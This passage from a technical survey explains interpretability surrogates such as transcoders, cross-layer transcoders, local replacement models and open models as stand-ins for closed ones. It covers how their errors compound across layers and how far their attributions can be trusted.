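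*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, notes that many comparisons between training on fixed text and on-policy distillation also differ in whether the original model's mistakes are filtered out. Training on fixed text often uses only the original's correct solutions, whereas on-policy distillation passes on everything the original does, including its bad habits. Removing incorrect solutions may help a model meant to replace the original, but a faithful copy has to learn the original's mistakes too.

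### Replacement parts and errors across layers

Researchers trying to explain a language model often replace parts of it instead of the whole. A typical model has a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The activations are the numbers that pass between these parts. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders, which use such features to predict an MLP's output from its input.

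Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss is a squared error plus a penalty for using many features:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

where y is the true output of the MLP in layer ℓ and ŷ is the prediction. On a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

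Ameisen and colleagues tested whether this was good enough by replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions and leaving attention unchanged. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. But the test only involved predicting one token after a given text. If the replacement model wrote a whole paragraph, its wrong tokens would also become part of its input.

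The transcoder was trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model, each layer receives activations that already contain the errors of the layers below. The same distribution shift therefore occurs even for a single token, across layers instead of time steps.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the effect in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained one set of transcoders on the original model's activations and another on activations that included the errors of earlier replacements. Both sets learned to match the model's final output, with KL divergence as the training loss instead of squared error. The table shows how much replacing all four MLPs increased the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

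| Transcoders trained on | Tested on the original's activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| The original's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

An increase of 0.18 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by about 16%, and an increase of 2.9 means it falls by about 94%.

The second row shows a limit of training a surrogate under the conditions in which it will be used. This training makes the replacement model as a whole much better, but the transcoders partly learn to cancel each other's errors, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a compensatory strategy. As a result, each transcoder is a poor imitation of the MLP it replaces. That might be acceptable in a replacement, but it would mislead someone who reads the features to find out what a particular MLP does.

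A third set of transcoders learned one layer at a time and performed better. Replacing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer increase is 0.52 to 0.76, so most of the four-layer increase is the sum of separate errors, and the rest comes from errors that make later ones worse. With only four layers, though, errors have few chances to compound.

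Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, VPD, splits the model's weights into small pieces and keeps only those that matter for a given input. It increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions they tested, so it was more stable than the transcoders but not always better. They also measured how much training the original model needed to reach the same loss. With only the necessary pieces switched on throughout the model, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

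### Activations that fit and outputs that don't

Squared error on activations has the same weakness as squared error on Q-values, because it counts differences that don't affect the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler surrogate that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and passes the result through one fitted linear map. On Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this surrogate fit the activations worse than transcoders did but kept the model's output closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Adding more terms to the surrogate improved its fit to the activations but not the model's output.

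Part of this advantage may come from the training objective, because they fitted the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained on squared error alone. Without the map, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues also found. Even so, the ranking by reconstruction error was the reverse of the ranking by output.

More recent figures for top-token agreement vary a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives about 50% for a model whose MLPs have all been replaced. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but measured this on prompts from its own memory tasks. Those prompts may have had much more predictable next tokens than the ones Ameisen and colleagues selected for being uncertain. The models and transcoders differ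 too, so the two figures don't show that replacement models have improved.

### What error terms restore

Since a replacement model so often gives a different token, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version, the local replacement model. For one particular prompt, they run the original and record the transcoder's error at every layer and position:

$$\text{error} = y - \hat{y}$$

They then add these errors back as constants and freeze the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors. Every activation and output matches the original exactly, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, this holds only for the given input, because the errors differ for each input.

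The exact match doesn't show that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also give a perfect match, because the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output. The transcoder's quality depends on how much of the output its features account for, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate with a replacement score. This score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt rather than from an error term. In an example they chose as representative, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders in each layer.

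The researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter", and sometimes it contains the most important step. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and odd capitals, and the model refused. Nearly everything active on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Freezing attention also hid how the model picked out 1945 when it answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, because that step depended on attention.

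A local replacement model can also respond differently from the original model to the same change in activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, and were much greater in size than in direction. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, matched the size of the effects less well and seemed to match their direction slightly less well.

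The choice of transcoder can affect such experiments more than the choice of language model does. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested whether editing features could change the word a model was about to write in a poem. The largest increase in the new word's probability ranged from 3.8-fold to about 10 million-fold, and the ranking of the results depended on the transcoder, not the model. Ratios can also make an effect look larger than it is. In one case, the probability rose 157-fold, but only to 0.0000045.

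A surrogate can also match a model's outputs even if its features don't follow the model's own steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this on a small logic task whose true computation was known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still produce the right outputs. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because a shortcut needs fewer of them. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

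### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Methods that inspect activations need access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models. Researchers therefore study open models and hope that the results also apply to closed ones. The open model then serves as a surrogate without being fitted to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such surrogates can be trusted, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

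Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They compared pairs of models at three levels:

- Prediction: do the models lean toward the same answer, and equally strongly? The measure is the log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), which anyone can calculate if the company reveals the probabilities of the top few tokens.
- Attribution: do they depend on the same parts of the prompt? Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds.
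- Mechanism: do their internals respond alike? This covers attention patterns and the size and direction of the change in the final activations when a part of the prompt disappears. Only the open models allow this comparison.

The table shows the median r² (squared correlation) between models. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word refers to.

| Measurement | BoolQ, by sentence | BoolQ, by word | WinoGrande |
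|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Attribution | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Agreement at one level often did not mean agreement at the next. Across all tests, agreement was higher on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Attention patterns were nearly the same in all the open models, but they were almost useless for predicting which sentences another model's answer depended on.

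The reason is visible in a formula for the change in log-odds:

$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Here Δz is the change in the final activations, and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no" in that model. Removing a sentence changes the activations by similar amounts in different models, but how far the change points toward "yes" or "no" differs between models. The answer depends on both the size and the direction of the change.

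The gap between prediction and attribution is partly an artifact of pooling questions whose answer is yes with those whose answer is no. The log-odds form a cluster for each answer, and any two competent models will agree on most of the answers. That alone produces a high r², much as a surrogate gets a high R² on Q-values by telling good states from bad ones. Among the yes questions, the medians were 0.50 for prediction and 0.43 for attribution, and among the no questions they were 0.41 and 0.43. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did, although this selection also narrows the range of log-odds and so tends to lower their correlation.

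We can therefore infer little about attributions from a high pooled score for predictions, and we shouldn't conclude that models generally agree on answers and disagree on reasons. An r² of 0.45 is still low, since repeated measurements of the same model gave at least 0.91.

A surrogate's accuracy also varies from prompt to prompt. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single part of the prompt most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Results were similar for other closed models. A researcher can therefore use the open model's attributions to tell where it is likely to predict the closed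 model well. The open model's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts.

These tests cover only short answers from a fixed list, so they don't show whether a surrogate would write similar text. They also require token probabilities, which aren't available for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so nobody outside the companies that develop them can run even the first comparison.
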